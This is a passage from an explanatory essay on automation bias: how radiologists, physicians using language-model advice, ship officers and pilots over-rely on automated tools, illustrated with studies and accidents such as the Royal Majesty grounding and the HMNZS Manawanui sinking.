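| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Accuracy falls steeply in every group, but the wrong suggestions may not have caused all of the fall, because no radiologist rated the mammograms without suggestions. If the inexperienced group would have been right 60% of the time unaided, the correct suggestions raised its accuracy by about 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 40. But if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions happened to be difficult, and the group would have rated them correctly only 35% of the time unaided, the wrong suggestions lowered its accuracy by just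 15 points.

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. A hospital that tested such a system only on cases the system handled well would therefore see little reason to prefer experienced staff. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that set the category too high, an error that can lead to needless tests. But they didn't simply copy the AI, since they departed from about a fifth of its correct suggestions.

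In a later study of omission errors, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten experienced readers from the UK's breast screening programme interpret 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The typical reader found 71% of these (about ten) without the AI, but only 39% (five or six) with it. Such misses are clear omission errors, because the AI gave readers no wrong statement to reject.

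False alarms did not make readers less accurate. On 14 cancer-free cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers were right 21% of the time alone and 39% of the time with the AI. Their low accuracy alone implies that these images looked suspicious to people as well. All the readers worked unaided first, so they may have improved partly because they were seeing the cases again, though that would make the decline on the missed cancers more striking. Readers may also have learned to expect false marks and given them little weight.

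Taib and colleagues recorded eye movements to look for an explanation. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that they concluded readers searched less thoroughly when the AI had marked nothing in the right place. On the missed cancers, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. This drop of about 6% seems too small to be the only reason readers lost nearly half of the detections. Readers may also have looked at the right spot and judged it less suspicious because the AI had left it unmarked.

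Wrong advice from a language model comes as fluent text. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources, but did not have to. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

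Graders scored each answer without knowing which group the physician belonged to. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their leading diagnosis and for the next steps they proposed, according to the trial's registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025). Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%.

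The raw gap is 11.6 points, but Qazi and colleagues report an adjusted gap of 14.0. The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores. The adjusted gap comes from a statistical model that also allows for other influences on the scores, such as differences between physicians or between cases. Random assignment balances these influences in the long run, but with only 22 physicians in each group, one group can start with an advantage by chance. For example, if the physicians with flawed recommendations would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others on the same advice, then the flawed advice lowered their scores by 14.0 points, even though the raw gap is only 11.6. The choice between the two figures hardly affects the conclusion, since the plausible range for the adjusted gap is 8.3 to 19.7 points.

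Both figures average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap in the flawed cases was about 28 points. On the same assumption, physicians given a flawed recommendation usually still named the right leading diagnosis, but they did so only about 62% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the group with error-free advice.

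*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that every physician in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken the training. The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but it does not show that the training was useless. It also had no group working without advice, so it cannot show that flawed recommendations were worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and accuracy fell well below it when the AI advice was wrong. After Qazi and colleagues' trial, researchers tested a behavioural nudge as an additional safeguard in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

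Sánchez describes a 2021 experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. This is evidence against the idea that physicians defer more to machines than to people, at least for written advice, so the word "automation" may mislead here. Unlike a colleague, though, a single AI system can give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it.

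### Collision avoidance and the rules of the road

A ship's officer can test a recommendation by checking whether it obeys the rules for avoiding collisions. For instance, two motor vessels meeting head-on should each turn to starboard. *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with imperfect aids that recommended which way participants should turn. In the first, safety was the only criterion, and the aid recommended the turn that would leave the greatest distance from the other ship. In the second, the criteria also included efficiency and the rules.

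Participants relied heavily, but not totally, on the aid in both experiments. They complied more readily when a recommendation agreed with the rules, even if it meant passing closer to the other vessel. Suppose a turn to port would leave 0.8 nautical miles between the ships, while a turn to starboard, which the rules favor, would leave only 0.5. Participants would tend to accept a recommendation to turn to starboard more readily than one to turn to port. This effect was stronger in the second experiment, where the aid took the rules into account.

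This may be sensible, because the other ship's officer expects people to follow the rules, and a turn that breaks them could provoke a response that removes the extra distance. But checking advice against the rules catches only some of the bad advice. The check takes little effort, and it lets through recommendations that look conventional but are based on a wrong position or overlook a third vessel.

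Wickens and colleagues also found that people's stated trust in the aid did not match how much they depended on it. This mismatch weakens any study that measures reliance by questionnaire, including the survey of mariners described earlier. It also fits the student experiment, where people rated the aid as less reliable than it was but still followed it.

### Do the results apply outside the laboratory?

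One objection is that the aids in these experiments err far more often than a real tool would. In Skitka's student task, the aid failed on 12% of events. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study, and the AI was wrong on 47% of the cases in Taib and colleagues'. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, half the recommendations in one group contained errors. Sánchez argues that such studies show people are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how much harm to expect in routine practice.

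A tool that errs less often probably does less total harm. If a radiologist accepts 60% of wrong suggestions, a tool that errs in 30% of cases leads to 18 commission errors per 100 cases, while one that errs in 2% leads to about one. This assumes the radiologist is equally likely to accept a wrong suggestion from either tool. They may be more likely to accept one from the better tool, because people become warier once they have seen a tool fail. Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected people's reliance more strongly than good experience did, and participants in the earlier life-support studies checked less if they had never seen the aid fail. An experiment with an unrealistically high error rate could therefore understate how readily people would follow a rare mistake.

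Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 study in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category to make the errors plausible. Radiologists often followed the altered ratings. Taib and colleagues avoided the problem by using mistakes a commercial system had actually made, though they chose an unusually large number of them.

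The best evidence on the total effect comes from routine screening. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists in the standard way. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. If radiologists had overlooked many cancers because the AI did not flag them, more cancers should have been found between screening rounds. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, which is good evidence against a large increase. Some women may still have had a cancer that a radiologist would have caught without the AI. The trial suggests that the extra detections in other women outweighed any such losses, though it covered only one system in one national programme.

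Another objection is that these errors don't show bias, because deferring can be the right policy even though it fails whenever the tool does. Checking is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents on average outweighs the time and effort it takes. That average is the chance that the advice is wrong, multiplied by the chance that a check would reveal the error and by the harm avoided. If advice is wrong 2% of the time and a check catches half the errors, it takes 100 checks on average to prevent one mistake. A radiologist with a long queue might reasonably skip some of those checks.

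Students in the experiment estimated that nearly one instruction in five was wrong, and a glance at an accurate gauge would have exposed the error. Skipping such a quick check is hard to defend. If they had been saving attention for the joystick task, they should have performed better on it than students without the aid, but the two groups' performance did not measurably differ. They also reported working just as hard as the students without the aid. The omission errors are easier to excuse, because avoiding them meant watching every gauge continuously instead of glancing at one when the aid gave an instruction.

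The medical studies are less decisive on this point. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had no way of knowing which suggestions were wrong, and without unaided ratings we cannot tell whether they would have done better by ignoring the system. Qazi and colleagues' physicians had other resources and about 12 minutes per case, but the trial does not show how long a full check would have taken. Taib and colleagues' readers did miss cancers with the AI that they could find without it, but the mix of cases was deliberately unusual, so the study cannot show whether relying on the AI would be a bad policy in ordinary screening. An operator can follow a reasonable policy and still harm a patient, so a hospital has reason to look for quicker checks even if it has no reason to blame the operator.

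The remaining objection is that participants may take less care in a simulator or a written case, where nobody gets hurt, than they would at work. Real stakes might make people more careful, but there is little evidence that they do. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, and this did not measurably improve their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, perhaps because they were more careful people to begin with. In Skitka's engine problem, students made much the same choices whether the nearest airport was close or far away, though the danger there was also imaginary.

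*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real consultations, tested whether physicians had adopted a chatbot's assessments wholesale. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's output from those of physicians who had not. The paper presents this as strong evidence against direct adoption. But following the chatbot is a commission error only when the chatbot is wrong, and the analysis compared notes in general without singling out those cases.

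Commission errors also occur in real care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which an older generation of automated software wrongly labelled patients' heart tracings as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Physicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, a lower rate than in most of the experiments, but one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm and prevent clots.

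## Not knowing the situation, the system's state or its limits

An operator can make mistakes with an automated tool even when it gives no bad advice. A watch officer may stop keeping track of the ship's position because a display seems to be tracking it. The officer may think the autopilot is off when it is on, or rely on an alarm that could not have sounded. The best-documented accidents of this kind involve autopilots, satellite receivers and electronic charts, which are older technologies than machine-learned tools.

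### Losing track of the situation

The standard definition of situation awareness, by the psychologist Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. A ship's officer reaches the first level by noticing a flashing red light, the second by recognising it as the buoy on a shoal, and the third by working out that the ship will reach the shoal in twenty minutes. An officer can reach the first level without reaching the other two.

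Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects these levels in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey, most of them with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. Some participants decided everything alone. For others, the system recommended a choice, carried out its choice once the participant agreed, carried it out unless the participant objected, or, in the fully automated version, decided everything itself. The researchers then made the system fail, so participants had to decide for themselves.

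People who had worked under full automation understood the situation less well than those who had decided by hand, although both groups had perceived its details about equally well. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control participants kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People choosing between two routes have to work out what each fact implies, which they don't have to do when watching a system choose. If that is right, putting more information on the screen may not restore awareness, because these participants had already taken the information in. The result also somewhat supports Bainbridge's remark that operators who follow advice get no practice in thinking.

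Complacency interferes earlier, with perception, because an operator who checks a gauge too seldom may never see it change. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first experimental evidence that this happens with automation. Participants in a simple flight simulation kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system occasionally missed a fault, which the participant was supposed to notice. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others.

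After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose system had varied in reliability. When participants only had to monitor the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. So they were able to read and watch the gauges, but other work drew their attention away, and they had little reason to look back at a steady system. This doesn't show that a person with no other duties would stay alert through a four-hour watch, since faults came far more often in the simulation than they do on a real bridge.

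### Seventeen miles off course

In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt. The ship was about 17 nautical miles west of where its officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to a cable on the roof of the bridge.

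About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the antenna of the ship's satellite navigation (GPS) receiver came loose. Without a signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps and from then on displayed two small abbreviations, SOL and DR. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the watch officer normally sat, and the installer had not connected an external alarm. The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's positions but no longer corrected for wind and current, which pushed the ship off its track by an average of about half a mile every hour.

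The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver that fed the electronic map, so the two always agreed. The small screen from which they copied the numbers also showed SOL and DR. The officers knew what both meant, but all the watch officers testified that they had not seen them.

The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which calculates position from land-based radio signals and was accurate where the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found their positions about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted steadily, the gap should have been well over ten miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

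On the last evening, the officers had better evidence of the ship's position outside the window than on the electronic map. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but its position matched the electronic map, so he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. The next watch officer never saw the second buoy in the lanes but told the master he had. He later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on its track and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. From about 20:30 his lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights and, after 22:10, blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action, and the ship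 grounded at 22:25.

In Endsley's terms, this officer mainly failed at understanding. He had heard about the red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and not normally visible from the shipping lanes. He did not ask what they meant for the ship's position, apparently because he trusted the position shown on the map. The NTSB describes the officers as "sailing the map display". A more watchful crew would not have helped unless someone had been willing to treat the lights as evidence against the position on the screen.

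The official probable cause of the grounding combines overreliance on the automated bridge with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. The second officer also misled the master about the buoy, and someone had left the depth sounder's alarm at zero, the harbour setting, instead of the usual three metres. At three metres, the alarm might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

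### Why officers silence alarms

Officers using modern electronic charts often get too many warnings, unlike those on the *Royal Majesty*, who got too few. The Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS) shows the ship's position on a chart in real time and sounds an alarm when, for example, the ship is about to enter shallow water. For DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS*, Danish and British marine accident investigators interviewed and observed 155 users on 31 ships. The heads of the two countries' investigation bodies reported that most operators disabled the alarms or ignored the alerts because so many false ones had reduced their confidence in them.

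The officers had practical reasons. An ECDIS draws the line between safe and unsafe water along a depth contour on the chart, and the available contours are often too far apart. If a ship needs 12 metres of water but the chart only has contours at 10 and 20 metres, the officer must use the 20-metre line, and the alarm will then treat water 15 metres deep as dangerous. Some alarms sounded whatever the settings were. Officers could have adjusted others during the voyage, but the menus were complicated, many users were unsure what a change would do, and company rules sometimes fixed the settings.

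Alarms are most frequent in narrow channels, where the crew is already watching closely and needs them least, so silencing them there can be sensible. But officers also dismissed or disabled them in coastal and open waters, where alarms are rarer and more useful and a single officer may be looking elsewhere. DMAIB found this hard to explain by annoyance alone. Habit seems likely to play a part, since an officer who has pressed the same button fifty times in a channel may press it again at sea without reading the message. In a 2019 survey by the insurer Shipowners' Club, which DMAIB quotes, 45% of all respondents and 60% of third officers agreed that crews silence alarms without investigating.

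The same users trusted the position on the chart because it was usually right. They seldom found a discrepancy when they checked it against landmarks or radar, so some came to regard the check as a waste of effort. The users who saw the point of checking had personally encountered a badly surveyed coast or a disrupted satellite signal. Similarly, in the flight simulation, people with a steady system noticed fewer of its failures.

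Users in the study also described benefits. They agreed that seeing the ship's position continuously was a major help to safety. Some said they looked out of the window more than before because they no longer had to walk to the chart table to plot a position. Officers on the open sea did not stare at the display, because hardly anything on it was moving. An electronic chart can make officers more aware of where the ship is while weakening the habits that would reveal an error in the chart.

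### When is an operator complacent?

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected that researchers had called operators complacent without working out how often a person should check. An operator with several instruments has to look away from each one most of the time. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency.

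A simple model shows what such a standard could look like. Suppose a tool fails λ times an hour on average, each check costs *c*, and every hour in which a failure goes unnoticed costs *h*. An operator who checks every *T* hours spends *c*/*T* an hour on checking. A failure will go unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so undetected failures cost λ*hT*/2 an hour. The total cost per hour is therefore

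*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

which is smallest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a tool takes the operator one minute, the tool fails once in 1,000 hours, and an hour with an undetected failure is as bad as losing 2,000 minutes of the operator's time. The best interval between checks is then exactly one hour. An operator who checks every hour will still leave a typical failure unnoticed for half an hour, and an investigator who looked only at that half hour might wrongly call the operator complacent.

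If the tool failed 100 times less often, the best interval between checks would be ten hours, which means a tenth as many checks. It is therefore reasonable to check a tool less often as it becomes more reliable, but the number of checks should fall much more slowly than the number of failures. An operator who makes only a hundredth as many checks in this case is checking too little.

Being ten miles off course does little harm in mid-ocean but can be fatal near a shoal, so a ship's officers should check more often as they approach land. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers were already writing down a position every hour, and a glance at the Loran-C receiver would have added a few seconds. If they never deliberately compared the two, it is hard to think of a plausible reason that would justify the omission, particularly on the last evening. So the objection does not excuse these officers, even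 though nobody can calculate exactly how often they should have checked.

This objection has more force against the laboratory evidence. Parasuraman and colleagues showed that people caught fewer of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They did not establish how many failures a sensible operator would have caught. Manzey and colleagues' life-support simulation comes closer to a standard for judging operators, because the researchers knew which readings a participant needed to verify each diagnosis.

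The word can also lead people to look for a solution in the operator's character. DMAIB argues that criticising officers for overreliance is unlikely to work if the behaviour comes from the system's design. When an alarm is nearly always false, telling officers to take every alarm seriously means asking them to ignore their own experience. Reducing false alarms gives them a reason to respond.

### Mistaking the mode

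A mode is a state of an automated system that determines how it responds to an operator's input. For example, pressing a car's accelerator in neutral revs the engine but doesn't drive the wheels. Mode confusion occurs when the operator thinks the system is in one mode but it is in another. A ship's operator may know exactly where the ship is and what it should do next, and still give commands that have no effect or the wrong effect.

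HMNZS *Manawanui*, a New Zealand navy ship, was surveying uncharted water beside a reef in Samoa on 5 October 2024. It had two azimuth thrusters, propeller units that swivel to push the ship in different directions. Under manual control, both responded to the officer's levers. Under autopilot, the port thruster pointed straight ahead and the starboard one made small corrections to hold the course. *Court of Inquiry*, the New Zealand Defence Force's final report, used this difference to work out the control mode from the ship's data recorder, so the time the autopilot came on is inferred.

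| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns onto a heading of 340°, towards land, under manual control. |
| about 18:13:08 | The autopilot comes on. |
| 18:13:36 | The watch officer and a supervising officer discuss drills for machinery breakdowns. |
| 18:14:47 | The watch officer tries to turn to starboard. The thrusters do not follow, and the ship holds 340°. |
| 18:15:20 | An alarm sounds on the electronic chart. Nobody on the recording comments on it. |
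| 18:15:53 | The watch officer demands a sharper turn and raises the power to about 75%. |
| 18:15:57 | The watch officer reports "no steering to starboard". |
| 18:16:43 | The watch officer orders the thrusters astern at 80% power. |
| 18:17:00 | Power reaches 100%, with both thrusters still pushing the ship ahead. |
| 18:17:20 | The commanding officer arrives and hears that the ship is at full astern and not stopping. |
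| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef for the first time, at about 10.7 knots. |
| 18:18:23 | The watch officer reports shutting the engines down. |
| 18:19:30 | The ship has almost stopped moving. |
| 18:19:58 | Someone reports that backup control produces no response either. |
| 18:27:34 | Someone asks about taking the ship "out of auto". |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengage the autopilot and regain control of the thrusters. |

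HMNZS Manawanui travelled 365 metres after first touching the reef. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024) had put the distance at about 635 metres, but the later figure of 365 metres is more credible. To cover 635 metres in the minute and a half before it stopped, the ship would have had to average nearly 14 knots, faster than it was going when it struck. All 75 people aboard survived, and the ship sank the next day.

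The autopilot kept the officer's commands from changing the direction of thrust, but the extra power still reached the propellers. Attempts to turn harder or to brake instead sped the ship up along its existing course, from about 6 knots to more than 10. Actions that would have been sensible in manual mode thus made the collision more violent.

The crew concluded that the thrusters had failed, which was reasonable because they could see that the thrusters were not responding to the levers. They had discussed the drills about a minute before the failed turn, so they may also have had breakdowns in mind, but this is a guess. The wrong diagnosis should still have led to the right action. The first step in the procedure for a failed thruster is to take the ship out of autopilot, but nobody did so.

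Calling for help did not immediately correct the mistake. The commanding officer reached the bridge 39 seconds before the impact. The watch officer had ordered full astern thrust and reported that the ship was applying it, although the thrusters were driving ahead. Anyone who accepted that report would look for a mechanical fault. A report of the raw readings, with the levers astern and the thrusters ahead, might have prompted a different question. More than nine minutes passed between the first impact and the question about "auto".

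The inquiry found no evidence of a loss of power or steering failure and gave human error as the direct cause. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) also lists twelve contributing factors, including training, supervision and haste. The commanding officer and the supervising officer both lacked the required qualification for this ship. The watch officer had it, so the qualification was not enough to prevent the confusion.

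The crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed on 6 July 2013, made the opposite mistake and thought automation was working when it had stopped. The Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco too high, and the pilot flying selected a mode for changing altitude. Because the altitude set in the system was above the aircraft, the automation began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle normally adjusts engine power to maintain speed. Pulling the levers back put it into a state called HOLD, in which it leaves them where the pilot has put them.

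The pilot believed the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft from getting too slow, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed in time that it wasn't. The target speed for the approach was 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to about 103 before its tail hit the seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died. The US accident investigators blamed the crew for mishandling the descent and monitoring the speed poorly. They also faulted the complexity of the automation and the way Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described it.

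The cockpit display did show the word HOLD. A pilot who read it would have known the mode, but would not have seen the danger if they expected the autothrottle to "wake up" when the speed fell. On the *Manawanui*, by contrast, seeing the word "autopilot" would probably have been enough to alert the crew. A clearer indicator helps operators who have lost track of the mode, but those who misunderstand what the mode does need training or a simpler system.

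Decision aids can have modes too. A hospital might run its image-reading software at a low threshold during the day, so that it misses few tumours, and at a higher one overnight to reduce false alarms. An unmarked scan is then weaker evidence of health at night, but a physician who doesn't know about the change will interpret it the same way at both times. The physician can still order another test in either mode, whereas the *Manawanui*'s watch officer could not turn the ship until someone switched the autopilot off.

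### Not knowing what the tool cannot do

An operator may follow the situation closely and know which mode the tool is in, but still rely on it for something it can't do. Its designers may never have given it the information it needs, tested it in those conditions or built it to detect that kind of danger. The collision display that omits boats without transponders has such a limit, as did one of the alarms on the *Royal Majesty*.

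That alarm compared the GPS receiver's position with one that the autopilot had calculated by dead reckoning, and sounded loudly if they differed by more than 200 metres. This works when a bad satellite signal makes the GPS position jump. But after the cable came loose, the receiver was using dead reckoning too, with the same speed and compass data as the autopilot. The two positions were equally wrong and would have stayed practically identical however far the ship drifted.

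The officers had learned from experience to trust the alarm. On earlier voyages, when something disturbed the satellite signal, the map jumped about and the alarm usually went off, and they had worked out a procedure for dealing with it. It was natural to conclude that a quiet alarm meant a good position. Every previous incident had supported that rule, but none had involved a receiver that switched to dead reckoning and stayed there. The alarm's record of correct warnings was evidence only about the kinds of failure that had already happened.

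The designers had a similar gap in their knowledge. The company that made the receiver programmed it to mark dead-reckoning positions as invalid, and assumed that other equipment would read the mark. The company that made the autopilot expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blank data or an unchanging position, and did not program its system to check for the mark. Each design was workable on its own, but the two were incompatible. The NTSB thought that a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers consider what would happen if each part failed, would probably have revealed the problem.

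Officers who use electronic charts also have trouble understanding the system's limits. Most of those in DMAIB's study handled everyday functions confidently but found it hard to explain the safety settings, the inaccuracies of the sensors or the quality of the surveys behind the chart. They tended to stop structured learning once they could do their daily tasks. Some distrusted the alerts but had unfounded confidence in the information on the screen. A chart based on a sparse or old survey can look as crisp as one based on a recent survey, so its appearance gives officers no reason to doubt it.

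People wrote the instructions that determine how an autopilot responds to a lost signal, so an engineer can read them and find out in advance what it will do. This is much harder with machine-learned tools. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, and nobody decides in advance which features of an image or a patient record will matter. The developers can describe the examples and measure the error rate on test cases, but they generally cannot tell from the numbers what the model will do with a case unlike any of these.

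In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) found that their models often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had contributed nothing to the training data. A model could also identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Because pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in another's, a model could score well partly by recognising the hospital. A physician who saw only the model's outputs would have had no obvious way to discover this, and a good score on X-rays from the original hospitals would have understated the problem.

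The operator may also get no sign that a case falls outside the range of the model's training data. The receiver on the *Royal Majesty* did display SOL and DR, though nobody noticed. An ordinary image classifier returns a category and a score, possibly a high one, for any picture in the right format, even one of the wrong part of the body. Designers can add a separate check for unusual inputs, but the operator then needs to know how well that check works.

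Clinicians at the bedside may also be unable to find a tool's limits. Sivaraman and colleagues had to split thousands of records into groups to identify the patients for whom the sepsis tool lost its advantage over clinicians. These limits can also change when the developer updates the model, as Goh and colleagues saw with GPT-4.

Older automation can also be opaque to its operators, because written rules are little help to the person on watch if nobody has explained them. The rules behind the *Royal Majesty*'s equipment existed in writing, but they were divided between two manufacturers, and the officers on the bridge never knew about the mismatch. Many officers in the electronic chart study opened the manual only as a last resort, and some found that it did not answer their question.

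A learned tool can be easier to test than the automation on a ship's bridge, where a shipowner cannot easily try out every combination of loose cables, settings and weather. A hospital can run a diagnostic model on thousands of stored cases with known outcomes, count its errors separately for different groups of patients, and repeat the test after every update. Physicians can learn some of the model's limits from the results, provided that the stored cases resemble their own patients and someone passes the results on.

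The *Royal Majesty*'s position error grew hour by hour because each estimate started from the one before. By contrast, a model that reads X-rays one at a time treats each patient separately, so a mistake on one does not affect the next. But if the model has learned a misleading pattern, it can make the same mistake with every patient who fits that pattern. If those patients are a small group, checking a few cases at random may miss the fault.

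An operator can ask a language model, unlike an autopilot, what it is bad at. The answer may be useful, but it comes from the same model and can be wrong while sounding just as fluent as its other replies. To test it, a physician needs independent evidence, such as results on local patients. Similarly, when the officers of the *Royal Majesty* plotted the GPS coordinates by hand, their plots could not reveal the error, but a comparison with the Loran-C receiver could have.

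## How deference delays a decision

An operator who realises that a tool is wrong, or that it has handed back control, still has to act before it is too late. The time left depends on when the tool alerted the operator and how long the operator kept relying on it. Tools also often save time, and some of the best evidence on delay comes from software that hospitals install to speed up treatment.

### The time budget

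As before, *H* is the time at which harm will occur and *r* is the time the remedy needs to take effect. If the first usable sign of trouble appears at time *a*, the operator's time budget is

*B* = *H* − *r* − *a*

Within that time, the operator has to notice the sign, regain a picture of the situation, decide and act. If these steps take *n*, *s*, *c* and *e*, the operator is in time only if

*n* + *s* + *c* + *e* ≤ *B*

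Here *e* is the time the operator takes to carry out the action, such as reaching for the controls, and *r* is the time the ship or the drug takes to respond. Adding the steps together is a simplification, because people sometimes act provisionally while they are still working out what is happening. For example, an officer might slow the ship before identifying the other vessel.

In an invented example, two ships are 3 nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots. They will collide in six minutes unless one starts to turn at least three minutes before the collision. The collision display sounds an alert four minutes before the collision, which leaves the officer 60 seconds. The officer takes 10 seconds to notice the alert, 45 to regain an understanding of the situation, 25 to decide and 10 to act. That makes 90 seconds, so the turn starts 30 seconds too late.

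Everyone in this example acted promptly, and the officer would have been in time if the alert had sounded half a minute earlier, when the ships were 2.25 miles apart instead of 2. But to give earlier alerts, the display must predict further ahead, so it will flag more vessels that would have passed clear. Officers who get too many of these warnings start silencing them, as the users of electronic charts did.

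### Four routes to delay

The late alert is one of four ways in which relying on a tool can use up the officer's available time. The other three can occur even if the alert sounds the full six minutes before the meeting and gives the officer 180 seconds, twice the time needed.

The officer may wait for the tool's answer. Suppose the officer sees the other ship but waits two minutes for the display to recommend a turn. If the officer then still needs 90 seconds, the turn starts 30 seconds too late. Using the answer can take time too. In the simulated consultations in Madrid, physicians with an AI assistant took about 35 seconds longer, which is harmless in a consultation but would use more than half of a 60-second budget.

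Disagreeing with the display can also delay the officer. If the officer wants to turn to starboard and the display recommends port, finding out why might take 100 seconds. This kind of delay affects conscientious operators most, since someone who always followed the display, or always ignored it, would act sooner. Checking the recommendation is valuable if there is time, but otherwise the officer may do better to follow the rules of the road.

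Finally, the tool may rank an urgent case too low. The display might list another vessel as a greater danger than the ship ahead, and the officer might spend two and a half minutes on that vessel first.

| | Time budget | Time lost | Total time used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early alert, no complications | 180 s | 0 s | 90 s | 90 s to spare |
| Late alert | 60 s | 0 s | 90 s | 30 s late |
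| Waiting for the tool's answer | 180 s | 120 s | 210 s | 30 s late |
| Resolving a disagreement | 180 s | 100 s | 190 s | 10 s late |
| Urgent case ranked second | 180 s | 150 s | 240 s | 60 s late |

A good tool can also shorten the steps. If the display cut the time needed to understand the situation again from 45 seconds to 15, even the officer with the late alert would need only 60 seconds and would be just in time.

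### Handovers and takeovers at sea

The time budget depends on whether the system returns control to the human (a handover) or the human takes control unprompted (a takeover). A handover normally comes with an alert, but in a takeover the operator has to notice the problem alone.

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested 32 participants, some trained navigators and others gamers, who supervised simulated ships remotely. They watched one ship or three, for 5 or 30 minutes, before anything went wrong. They then had a critical window of 20 or 60 seconds, and only some had a decision support system. Each participant first dealt with a handover, in which the automation detected the critical event, and then a takeover, in which they had to detect it themselves.

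Participants did worse when they supervised three ships, had only 20 seconds, or had no decision support. The last result is evidence against the general claim that decision aids slow people down. Someone who has just been watching two other ships has a lot to learn in 20 seconds, and an aid that supplies some of that information may save more time than it takes to read. However, the experiment did not introduce the kinds of error discussed earlier, so it does not show what happens when the aid is wrong.

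Monitoring for longer affected people's boredom but had only minor effects on their performance. This is mildly reassuring, although half an hour is far shorter than a normal watch. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. The five factors can combine in 32 ways, so an experiment with 32 people can measure the average effect of each factor better than it can measure how factors interact, such as whether decision support helps more when time is short. Because everyone did the handover first, practice could have hidden some of the extra difficulty of a takeover.

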